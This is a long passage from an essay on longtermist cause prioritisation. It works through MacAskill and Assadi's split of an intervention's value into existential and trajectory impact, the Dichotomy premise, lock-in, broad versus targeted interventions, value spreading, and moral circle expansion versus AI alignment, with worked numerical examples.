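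If surveillance added only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.01 points, which is a one-in-10,000 chance of sparing everyone alive. If a permanent tyranny would be as bad for them as death, that is worth 800,000 lives in expectation. It would be hard to dismiss a benefit of that size by saying that privacy always comes first. But the advantage depends on a difference of 0.02 points between estimates of the chance of tyranny, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. An official who wanted the system could easily persuade himself that the lower estimate was right.

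A government that still thought surveillance was necessary should have to argue for it in public and win a vote. The law could expire after a few years unless parliament renewed it, and a court could control access to the recordings. These conditions would address much of the objection from legitimacy but less of the objection from freedom, because a later government with a large majority could remove the court and would inherit the cameras. A secret system would be harder to defend in every respect, because citizens could not refuse it, outsiders could not check whether it had ever stopped anyone, and its discovery could destroy the trust that the country's other defences depend on.

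## Dividing an intervention's value between survival and the quality of the future

Mass surveillance could make life worse for centuries without ever becoming a permanent tyranny. Someone who judges surveillance only by its effect on existential risk gives that loss no weight. To include it, they have to estimate both how likely a catastrophe is and how good the future would be without one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's value along these lines. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*. MacAskill and Assadi compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain from the action is

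*P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub>.

Subtracting *P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub> and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us write the gain as

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

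MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary case called Strong World Government to show that improving the chance of survival can conflict with improving the quality of the future. In this case, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. If the world's governments unite under a strong central authority, the risk of extinction from these weapons this century falls from 1 per cent to 0. But the authority would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time.

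Let the future without the world government be worth 1 if humanity survives, and ignore all other risks. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, although anyone who followed Maxipok strictly would have to support it.

Whether the world government is worth having depends on the size of the risk and how long the harm lasts. It would be worth having if the terrorists had more than a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would also be worth having at the original 1 per cent if it collapsed after the first hundredth of humanity's future. If the future's value is spread evenly over time, the harm would then be 0.0005, against a benefit of 0.01. The case shows that a policy can reduce existential risk and still make the future worse in expectation, but it gives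 no evidence about how often real policies do.

### A reform that does less for survival and more overall

Conversely, a reform with little effect on existential risk can be better than a project designed to reduce it. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible future if it does. MacAskill (2025) uses these starting figures in *Better Futures* and says they are close to his own views. The effects of the two interventions in the table are invented.

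| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.800 | 0.100 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Laboratory alarms | 0.805 | 0.100 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Constitutional reform | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.0001 | 0.000801 | 0.000901 |

The alarms have five times the existential impact of the reform, but the reform does 1.8 times as much good overall. If Daniel only wants to reduce existential risk, he should install the alarms. But if he wants to reduce it because a catastrophe would destroy so much value, he should prefer the reform, since it adds more value overall.

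The reform's lead over the alarms depends on a small and uncertain increase in the value of a surviving future, from 0.100 to 0.101. The reform would be worth less than the alarms if it raised that value to only 0.1004, or if the full increase had less than about a 50 per cent chance of lasting.

The comparison also depends on whether the reform improves the future by a fixed amount or in proportion to its value. Suppose a surviving future would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the reform still added 0.001, its total gain would be about 0.0013, compared with 0.0025 for the alarms. If it made the future 1 per cent better, as it does in the table, its total gain would be 0.0045, again more than that of the alarms. An advocate therefore has to say whether the reform would add less or more value to a future that was already better.

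### Where survival ends and quality begins

The formula gives a definite answer to how much of an intervention's value comes from each part, but that answer depends partly on choices about bookkeeping. Multiplying out the gain produces three terms:

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>b</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>) + (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

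The last term is an interaction, which exists only because the action changes both survival and quality. MacAskill and Assadi's formula includes it in trajectory impact, but one could just as well include it in existential impact or give half to each. The interaction is only 0.000001 for the constitutional reform, but for a very large change it can determine which part looks more important. If a reform raised both *P* and *K* from 0.5 to 1, the total gain would be 0.75. Their formula would count 0.25 of this as existential impact and 0.50 as trajectory impact. Counting the interaction as existential impact instead would swap the two figures.

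The definition of catastrophe makes a bigger difference. Suppose there are only two possible futures, one worth 100 and one in which a lock-in of bad values leaves it worth 40. A reform raises the chance of the better future from 50 to 60 per cent, so the expected value rises from 70 to 76. If only a future worth less than 10 is a catastrophe, neither future counts as one, and the whole gain of 6 is trajectory impact. If any future worth less than 50 is a catastrophe, the lock-in counts as one. Avoiding it is worth 60, the difference between the two futures, and the reform makes it 10 percentage points less likely, so the whole gain of 6 from the same reform is existential impact.

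Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of 0, where a best feasible future is worth 100 per cent. Setting the threshold at exactly 0 would arguably reclassify almost all current longtermist work as work on the quality of the future, because even a world taken over by a hostile AI would probably not be worth exactly 0. Greaves instead defines an existential catastrophe by the loss relative to the value humanity could expect. On MacAskill's figures, the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one in expectation, so a lock-in that left it worth 0.5 per cent would destroy about 94 per cent of its expected value. That would be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, but on Forethought's it would count as survival with a very poor future.

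*Existential risk, and an alternative framework* divides the subject differently, partly for this reason. It objects that "existential risk" blurs two ways of affecting the future: making civilisation last longer and raising its average value while it lasts. Dividing the subject this way requires no threshold for how much loss counts as a catastrophe. But preventing a permanent tyranny would then count as raising the average, even though nearly everyone who worries about existential risk wants to prevent one.

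A further problem is that the worlds most in need of saving may have less valuable futures than average. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and a surviving future is worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one. In a badly run world, the risk is 38 per cent and a surviving future is worth 1 per cent. If we learn that our efforts have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the badly run world, so the future we saved is worth on average only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one.

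This can make the split misleading. Suppose a project halves the risk in both kinds of world and has no other effect. The chance of survival rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Before the project, the average surviving future was worth about 12 per cent, because well-run worlds were more likely to survive, so the formula gives an existential impact of 1.2 percentage points. But most of the worlds the project saves are badly run, which lowers the average quality of the survivors, so the trajectory impact is about −1.0. The total gain is only 0.19 points. Someone who read the parts separately might think the project had made society worse, although it only helped people survive.

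The total is therefore a better basis for choosing between interventions than either part. Splitting the total still helps to check whether an advocate has evidence about safety, quality or both.

### Dichotomy

A defender of Maxipok can accept the arithmetic but deny that anyone can do much about *K*. Bostrom suggests that existential risk is most useful as a concept if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a premise they call Dichotomy, which is that, whatever we do, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one of futures with little or no value and one of futures with some high value. If futures within each cluster differ little in value, and we can affect the chance of ending up in one or the other, the only way to improve the future much is to make the bad cluster less likely.

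They also state Maxipok more exactly, as the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieved 90 per cent of the greatest possible total gain might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. The constitutional reform would be a counterexample if the alarms were the only alternative, since it does more good overall but has only a fifth of the alarms' existential impact. If Dichotomy were true, the reform could not have its effect on *K*.

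#### Convergence on a good society

One defence of Dichotomy is that a civilisation good enough to survive will keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough. Perhaps a society that could achieve 1 per cent of what is possible would go on to achieve 90 per cent.

They reply that a single immortal dictator would not be subject to that pull. He might discover what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because he did not want to change his mind. Freer societies could also go wrong, through moral mistakes or because earlier decisions limited their options.

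An economic version of the argument is harder to dismiss. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but they can always do more good with more money. If our descendants are enormously rich, even a weak desire to do good might therefore determine most of their spending. But some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as a wish to own as many star systems as possible. People may also be wrong about what is good, however rich they are. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a rich civilisation that builds endless temples to its favourite god.

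#### A limit on how good the future can be

Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best feasible future may not be much better than an ordinary good one. An ordinary good future might have a hundred billion happy people at any time, free to live as they like, without war or environmental destruction. It is hard to believe that anyone should trade this for a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. Dichotomy follows if such a society is close to an upper limit on value and most surviving civilisations would do about as well.

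The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that we are still far below it. A limit also makes the value of our actions depend on facts about distant parts of the universe. If the universe already contains many happy aliens, its total value may be close to the limit, so adding happy people on Earth would add less value. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that what we should do today could depend on whether such aliens exist.

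Their stronger objection is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, even if a utopia with ten times as many people does not seem ten times as good. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If a utopia in our solar system is near the upper limit, a hell that filled all those systems could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of such a hell would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. People with the power to end their own lives might not remain in misery, but beings without that power would have no such protection. So a limit on goodness alone could support hastening extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok's defenders want.

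#### The best uses of resources may be far better than the rest

The remaining defence is that one use of resources may be vastly more valuable than almost everything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy "valorium". If nothing else people are likely to do produces even a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that makes anything else wastes nearly all of its potential. Futures would then fall into two clusters, but many peaceful and happy civilisations would be in the nearly worthless one.

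The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. A ratio of two is far below a thousand, and the experiences of present-day humans are weak evidence about the best experiences any being could have.

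#### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. Suppose a group that makes valorium controls 30 per cent of all resources, and nobody else makes anything of value. On a scale where valorium everywhere would be worth 1, the future is then worth 0.30. If better moral education before the resources were divided raised the group's share to 31 per cent, the future would be worth 0.31. The future's value can therefore fall anywhere between the clusters, and people can change it by means other than preventing a catastrophe.

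This argument works best if there are only a few groups. If thousands of them chose their values independently, good and bad choices would tend to average out. Nearly every future that avoided catastrophe would then be worth about the same, and Dichotomy would hold again. But their choices probably wouldn't be independent, since all the groups would inherit values from the same small world.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that if we give some credence to Dichotomy and some to a view on which the value of futures varies smoothly, we should assign substantial probability to futures of middling value. This is a reason not to be sure that trajectory impact is negligible, but it doesn't show that trajectory impact will usually decide which intervention to choose.

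Suppose, in the earlier example, that surviving civilisations might converge on a future worth 0.9 whatever we do. If they did, the alarms would gain 0.0045 and the reform only 0.0009. The alarms' lead would be about nine times the reform's lead in the original case, so a 10 per cent credence in convergence would be enough to make the two interventions about equal in expectation. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably false can therefore still have good reason to put survival first.

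Published criticism has focused on how strong the claims are. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, points out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can serve people better than the alternatives even if it gives bad advice about an imaginary world government. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a broader principle of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. They recommend working on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. But they do not show that people who tried to follow this advice would make better choices than people who followed Maxipok.

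Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He thinks most lock-ins with predictable bad effects would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been, so preventing them would reduce existential risk even at the 90 per cent threshold. If he is right, people who follow Maxipok will already be working against most of the lock-ins that worry MacAskill and Assadi. The disagreement is about how common milder lock-ins are, and there is no historical record of permanent lock-ins that could settle it.

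### Whether improvements last

Trajectory impact would also be negligible if the effects of everything except extinction faded over time. Wars, dictatorships and changes of values might seem important for a few centuries but make no difference after a million years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support Max-PS, which aims only at survival, and not Maxipok. Someone who believed it would have no long-term reason to fear a tyranny, since its effects would fade, or to stop AI from replacing us, since the machines would continue a civilisation that humans began.

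The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises a more moderate doubt in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Extinction is permanent, and if humanity survives a temporary period of danger, its survival may be stable too. But Mogensen thinks that attempts to improve values and institutions are "far more vulnerable to wash-out", unless some event locks the improvements in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on expecting such an event soon.

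MacAskill replied that a lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Possible causes include artificial general intelligence, which could enforce the same institutions indefinitely, and the settlement of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group could defend a star system against much stronger attackers because the distances are enormous, targets so far away are hard to aim at, and the defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attackers want. If so, the first group to claim a system might keep control of it, and the group's values might last as long as that control.

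A reform would not have to last into the distant future to affect it, just as an inspectorate that prevents an accident can later close without undoing the benefit. MacAskill compares history to billiards, in which one ball moves another. In a hypothetical example, the commissioner's office closes after forty years, but while it exists she persuades governments to add a review clause to a treaty on the ownership of other star systems. A century later, the clause prevents one country from keeping most of those systems.

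Such chains are easy to imagine but hard to predict, and the clause might instead give a future tyrant an opportunity to rewrite the treaty. Mogensen was not persuaded that lock-in is more likely than extinction. His gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but he said he had not thought about it much and that the answer depends on what "lock-in" means.

Lock-in could also be more likely than extinction and still be unlikely. In the same discussion, MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for the extinction of intelligent life from Earth this century at about 1 to 5 per cent, so a 6 per cent chance of lock-in would exceed it. If the constitutional reform had lasting effects only through lock-in, at that chance it would have to raise the value of the locked-in future from 0.100 to about 0.117, or by about 17 per cent instead of 1 per cent, to produce the average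 improvement of 0.001 in the table. A higher chance of lock-in would reduce the improvement needed, so the case for the reform requires an estimate of that chance and not just a comparison with extinction.

Some permanent changes to civilisation's course are worth little. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of civilisation over time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. A "gain" raises the whole curve by a fixed amount, while an "advancement" makes everything happen earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilisation has a million years left and is worth 1 a year now and 10 a year at the end. A gain of 0.01 a year adds 10,000. If the date of humanity's end stays the same, an advancement of one year adds only about 9, because it replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level. If the advancement also brings the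 end forward by a year, it reduces the total by about 1. A campaign that only hastens a reform governments would have adopted anyway is closer to an advancement than to a gain.

MacAskill and Assadi also want to delay some lock-ins so that people have more time to think. They suggest that major treaties could expire unless governments renewed them, and that countries could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Such reforms would improve the future by keeping bad decisions reversible. But an expiry date can also end a good treaty, so a campaigner has to judge whether the greater danger is that a flawed treaty becomes permanent or that opponents let a good one lapse.

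### How much is at stake in survival and in quality

Given an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, MacAskill thinks there is much more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring that humanity survives. Removing all existential risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, which would raise expected value by 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise its value from 10 to 100 per cent. At an 80 per cent chance of survival, that is an expected gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing all existential risk.

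Other estimates give very different ratios. Each row of the table uses a pair of figures from Forethought's series, except the last, which uses invented figures for someone who expects the future to go well.

| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfect quality | Quality gain ÷ survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
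| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Raising quality can add more value than raising the chance of survival whenever quality is further from 100 per cent. The argument therefore depends on MacAskill's pessimism about the quality of the future, and the defences of Dichotomy are also relevant to that pessimism. If surviving civilisations tend to become nearly ideal, the last row is closer to the truth.

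The ratio also depends on which future counts as 100 per cent. MacAskill's "best feasible" future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the benchmark were half as good, the same expected future would score 20 per cent instead of 10, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16. A more ambitious benchmark makes the shortfall look larger, but doesn't make any of it easier to remove.

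A person-affecting view can also favour improving the quality of the future. In Tremlett's symposium, the researcher Michael St Jules, who leans towards such a view, argued that preventing extinction saves only the billions who would die, while improving a future in which humanity survives could help vastly more. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist. St Jules agreed, but replied that one can still prefer that whoever exists has a better life.

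Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists seem to pay more attention than before to AI risks other than extinction, and says she has seen little discussion of why in terms of the very long run. Her possible reasons range from the speed of AI progress to sociology, so the change is not itself evidence that the quality of the future matters more.

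The gains of 72 points and 2 points measure only the size of each problem, not how much of it Daniel's money would solve. If $10 million could remove a tenth of existential risk, it would gain 0.2 points. If the same money spent on reform could close a thousandth of the gap in quality, it would gain 0.072 points, so the risk project would be better even though the quality problem is 36 times as large. MacAskill regards the difficulty of making progress on quality as the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly comparable priority.

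## Comparing types of intervention when means and ends are mixed

MacAskill compares whole categories of work when he gives work on survival and work on quality roughly comparable priority. Daniel and Ruth have to choose between projects, and one project can belong to several categories. The commissioner for future generations is an institutional reform, a possible means of reducing existential risk and, for Ruth, something worth having for its own sake. Asking whether institutional reform is "better" than reducing existential risk can therefore easily lead to mistakes.

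### Four errors

One error is to rank an end against a means to it. Suppose a foundation asks its staff whether to prioritize reducing existential risk or reforming institutions. This is like asking a commuter whether she would rather get to work or take the bus. If the foundation values reform only because it lowers risk, lowering risk takes priority by definition, and the staff still don't know whether to fund a reform such as the commissioner. They should compare that reform with another means of lowering risk, such as alarms in pathogen laboratories.

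Another mistake is to count one benefit under both headings. Suppose, with invented figures, that the commissioner lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. An evaluator enters 8,000 lives under "existential risk" and another 8,000 under "better government", because ministers will make wiser decisions. But the office lowers the risk through those wiser decisions, so the total is still 8,000. If the decisions also save 500 people from floods, the total is 8,500.

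An evaluator can also mistakenly count side benefits for only one option. Suppose she recommends the commissioner, who saves 8,500 lives, over laboratory alarms that save 8,200 by preventing extinction. Her figure for the commissioner includes lives saved from floods, but her figure for the alarms omits the ordinary outbreaks they would also prevent. If those outbreaks would have killed 600 people, the alarms save 8,800 lives, more than the commissioner does. Evaluators can make the same mistake with harmful side effects, which people tend to overlook in projects they like.

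The remaining error is to compare the average effects of two types of intervention when the choice is between the next projects to be funded. Suppose a government has spent $20 million on laboratory alarms. The first $10 million protected the most dangerous laboratories and saved 15,000 lives in expectation, and the second saved 3,000. The average is 9,000 lives per $10 million, more than the 5,000 a reform campaign would save for the same amount. But the next $10 million spent on alarms would protect laboratories that are safer still, and might save only 1,000.

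### Broad and targeted interventions

In his talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked whether it is better to focus on specific challenges that humanity will face or on its general capacity to deal with whatever comes. His goal was wider than Daniel's. In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argues that what matters most, in expectation, is the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. A broad intervention could therefore serve his goal better than a targeted one without being better at preventing catastrophe.

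EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* points out that the distinction combines the number of causal paths with the number of causal steps. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in many ways, each of which takes many steps. Handing out bed nets saves lives in one way, in a few steps. But an intervention with many paths doesn't always have many steps, and one with a single path doesn't always have few. A campaign for a treaty against one virus is targeted but indirect, since it works along a single path with many steps. A refuge stocked with food is broad, because it could protect people in several kinds of disaster, but it is also fairly direct.

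Many paths to success can make up for many steps along each path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reform could help through ten independent paths, each with a one-in-three chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 98 per cent. But the paths are rarely independent. If all ten begin with ministers reading the commissioner's reports, and the chance of that is one in ten, the chance that any path works is at most one in ten.

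#### What an altruist could have done in 1500 or 1800

Several writers defend broad interventions by imagining people in the past who tried to help the far future. Beckstead's example, which the EA Forum entry quotes, is a man in 1500 who reads a story about something like a telephone and wants future people to have rapid long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste his time, and he would do better to become a teacher or to resist political and religious threats to science.

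Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology. If he tried to pick a specific issue that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly choose wrongly, but he might correctly guess that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would be important. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse in order to prevent the end of humanity. He could instead have made a small but real contribution to economic growth or science, which eventually produced vaccines and enough wealth to pay for work on existential risk.

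These examples show how hard it is to prepare for a technology that nobody understands yet. They are less convincing as a comparison between broad and targeted work. Branwen's Englishman, like Clancy's philanthropist, might have made people richer and raised existential risk. The examples also compare what whole societies achieved with what one badly informed person failed to do. An altruist who promoted peace in 1800 would have contributed a little to a cause that had little success. A century of campaigning by peace societies did not prevent the First World War. Some targeted work was also available in 1800, since Edward Jenner had published his results on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and vaccination eventually eradicated the disease.

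#### Ord's reply

Toby Ord thinks the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading for another reason. According to the EA Forum entry, he argues that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. We know what these technologies are, so targeted work can achieve far more than it could in 1500. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but less so for dangers nobody has thought of. For those, the case for general capacities is as strong as ever.

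Ord adds that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted ones. He concludes that people should favour targeted work even if they disagree, within reason, about the merits of the two. To see why, suppose each doubling of the money for a kind of work does a fixed amount of good. If broad work has 20,000 times as much money, doubling its budget would have to do 20,000 times as much good as doubling the targeted budget for an extra dollar to do equal good in either.

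That is a strong argument against giving the next dollar to schools or scientific research in general, but a much weaker one against funding the commissioner, whose work is also a broad intervention. Governments spend enormous sums on education, but few pay anyone to examine draft laws for their effects on future people. A particular broad project can therefore be as neglected as a targeted one.

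### Spreading values or preventing extinction

In April 2013 Tomasik published a more ambitious comparison on his website, Reducing Suffering. He imagines Bob, who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible and hopes that people will one day fill it with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce happiness as efficiently as possible. Bob assumes that his first task is to make sure humanity survives and settles space. Tomasik thinks Bob should try to win more supporters for his values. (Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because settling space could produce astronomical amounts of suffering.)

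Let *P* be the probability that humanity settles space, *N* the number of people competing to decide what happens there, and *U* the number who want utilitronium. If each person has an equal influence, and Bob sees almost no value in what the others would create, the expected value of the future by his standards is

*P* × *U*/*N*.

Raising either *P* or *U* by 1 per cent of its present value makes this product 1 per cent larger, so Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guesses that an organisation with several million dollars would be lucky to achieve a 0.1 per cent improvement against extinction, but could plausibly increase the number of utilitronium's supporters by 1, 5 or 10 per cent. Nearly everyone already wants to avoid extinction, and governments spend heavily on some of the dangers, whereas hardly anyone has tried to promote utilitronium.

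The advantage disappears as the movement grows. If 50 million of 500 million people already supported utilitronium, 50,000 converts would increase support by only 0.1 per cent. The calculation also changes if Bob sees some value in other people's futures. In Tomasik's example, one person in 100,000 supports utilitronium, and a future without it is worth a ten-thousandth as much as a future with it. Spreading values is then better only if it achieves a percentage increase more than 11 times as large as work against extinction would. Tomasik thinks it easily could, since there would be only 5,000 supporters at the start.

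Most people are not much like Bob. Suppose a tenth of those who will shape the future share Daniel's values, and he thinks the futures other people want would be half as good as the one he wants. By his standards, raising the chance of survival by 1 per cent would then do 11 times as much good as raising the number of people who agree with him by 1 per cent. Because he starts with so many allies, finding another 1 per cent would also be much harder for him. Tomasik's argument is strongest for people whose values are rare and who see little good in anyone else's.

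#### Competition between values

Two months later, in *Against moral advocacy*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued against trying to change society's long-term values in the hope that those values will eventually determine how it uses its resources. He thought it far-fetched that anyone could do this, but his main claim was that it would not be particularly desirable even if possible.

Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's arguments. He later added a note saying he had underestimated the value of compromise and now disagreed with his essay insofar as it encouraged people to "defect" in prisoner's dilemmas. These are situations in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other side does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate.

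An invented example shows how spreading values can create a prisoner's dilemma. Two groups with rival values each expect to control half of the future, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Each group can spend its money on safety, which adds 4 percentage points to that chance, or on spreading its values, which takes 10 percentage points of influence from the other group. If both spread their values, the effects cancel out. Each group cares only about the chance of survival multiplied by its own share of influence.

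| | The other group works on safety | The other group spreads its values |
|---|---|---|
| This group works on safety | 0.440 | 0.336 |
| This group spreads its values | 0.504 | 0.400 |

Each group gets a better result by spreading its values, whatever the other does. But if both do so, each gets 0.400, whereas each would get 0.440 if both worked on safety. Bob's calculation leaves this out because it counts the influence he takes from other people as a gain without subtracting their loss. An evaluator who wants to know what is best for everyone therefore cannot use a measure based on only one side's interests.

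Tomasik still approves of using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about, which he thinks everyone should welcome. He objects to campaigns that merely promote one group's values at the expense of projects that would benefit everyone. The distinction is reasonable, but compromise is not always fair to those who have no part in it. The campaign against slavery took from slave owners something they wanted to keep, and a compromise between the owners and their business rivals could have left the slaves enslaved. Future people and animals are in a similar position because they cannot bargain.

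Such a campaign might not need to win completely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that even fairly little concern for suffering might prevent a lot of it. For example, if a cruel method of production is only 1 per cent cheaper than a humane one, people who care slightly about the victims may be willing to pay the difference. A campaigner could achieve that without taking much from anyone.

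### Moral circle expansion and AI alignment

Jacy Reese Anthis (2018) compares moral circle expansion with AI alignment in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*. Moral circle expansion means getting people to care about sentient beings they now neglect. AI alignment means making it more likely that an artificial general intelligence will behave as its designers want. Anthis tentatively favours moral circle expansion, and he co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how to achieve it.

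One of his reasons is that he expects the far future to be worth close to nothing on balance, with a significant chance that it will be very bad. Powerful beings have exploited weaker ones throughout history, and he fears this will continue. He worries most about artificial minds, or minds so small or strange that nobody recognises their suffering, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids. He is less worried that factory farming will continue, because it is an inefficient way to produce food. His other main reason is that very few people work on expanding the moral circle.

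The first reason greatly affects the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good future is worth 10, a bad one −10 and extinction 0, and that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The table shows what one extra percentage point would add in each case.

| Chance that a surviving future is good | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from one more point of good futures |
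|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0.16 |
| 40 per cent | −0.02 | 0.16 |

If the future will probably be good, work on survival does more good whenever the same money would raise the chance of survival by more than two percentage points for each point it could add to the chance that the future is good. If good and bad futures are equally likely, raising the chance of survival has no expected value. Anthis makes the related point that expanding the moral circle could make the difference between the worst futures and the best, while preventing extinction makes the difference only between no future and whatever future we get. But he does not rely on this, since the size of the possible difference is little evidence of how much anyone can change the outcome.

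The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that we should preserve civilisation even if we doubt that the future will be good, because later generations will be better placed to decide whether it should expand or shrink. Anthis replies that this assumes they will choose well. A civilisation that uses suffering minds as labour is unlikely to stop itself, so the option to stop still has some value but is least useful in the worst futures.

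The objection Anthis finds most compelling is that technical research may be more tractable than social change, meaning that extra effort on it makes more difference. He admits that his view rests mostly on intuition. He also warns that aligning AI is different from preventing extinction, because an AI that ignored its designers might still create a civilisation full of sentient beings.

The two programmes also depend on each other. The designers' kindness may not matter if nobody can make an AI system do what they want, but if the system does exactly what they want, their indifference to strange minds could become permanent. If designers have a 90 per cent chance of controlling their systems and, given control, a 20 per cent chance of caring about all sentient beings, the chance of both is 18 per cent. Raising the chance of control by 10 points would bring this to 20 per cent, while raising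 the chance of concern by 10 points would bring it to 27 per cent. With the two figures reversed, a 10-point gain from alignment work would help more. So even someone who shares all of Anthis's values has to know which of the two is now less likely to go well.

### A 5 per cent risk and a 10 per cent improvement

*Permanent Societal Improvements*, by the pseudonymous writer Larks (2015), offers a simple model for choosing between making humanity more likely to survive and making its future better. Suppose humanity has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in 2100, and will fill space with happy and virtuous people if it survives. Removing the risk raises the chance of survival from 95 to 100 per cent, which increases the expected value of the future by about 5.3 per cent (100/95 ≈ 1.053). Making the settled universe 10 per cent better increases the expected value by 10 per cent, so it is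 worth nearly twice as much as removing the whole risk.

The result depends on the starting figures. At a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9.1 per cent, removing it would be worth as much as the 10 per cent improvement, and at higher risks it would be worth more. Like MacAskill's comparison of 72 points with 2, the model leaves out the resources needed to achieve either.

Larks excludes improvements that somebody would make later anyway, which are closer to what Ord calls advancements. But in the model, the improvement has no effect on survival. The next table shows what happens to Larks's 10 per cent improvement if it also changes the risk, using invented figures for those changes.

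| Effect of the improvement on the 5 per cent risk | Increase in expected value |
|---|---|
| Falls to 3 per cent | 12.3 per cent |
| No change | 10 per cent |
| Rises to 8 per cent | 6.5 per cent |
| Rises to 9.1 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Rises to 13.6 per cent | 0 |

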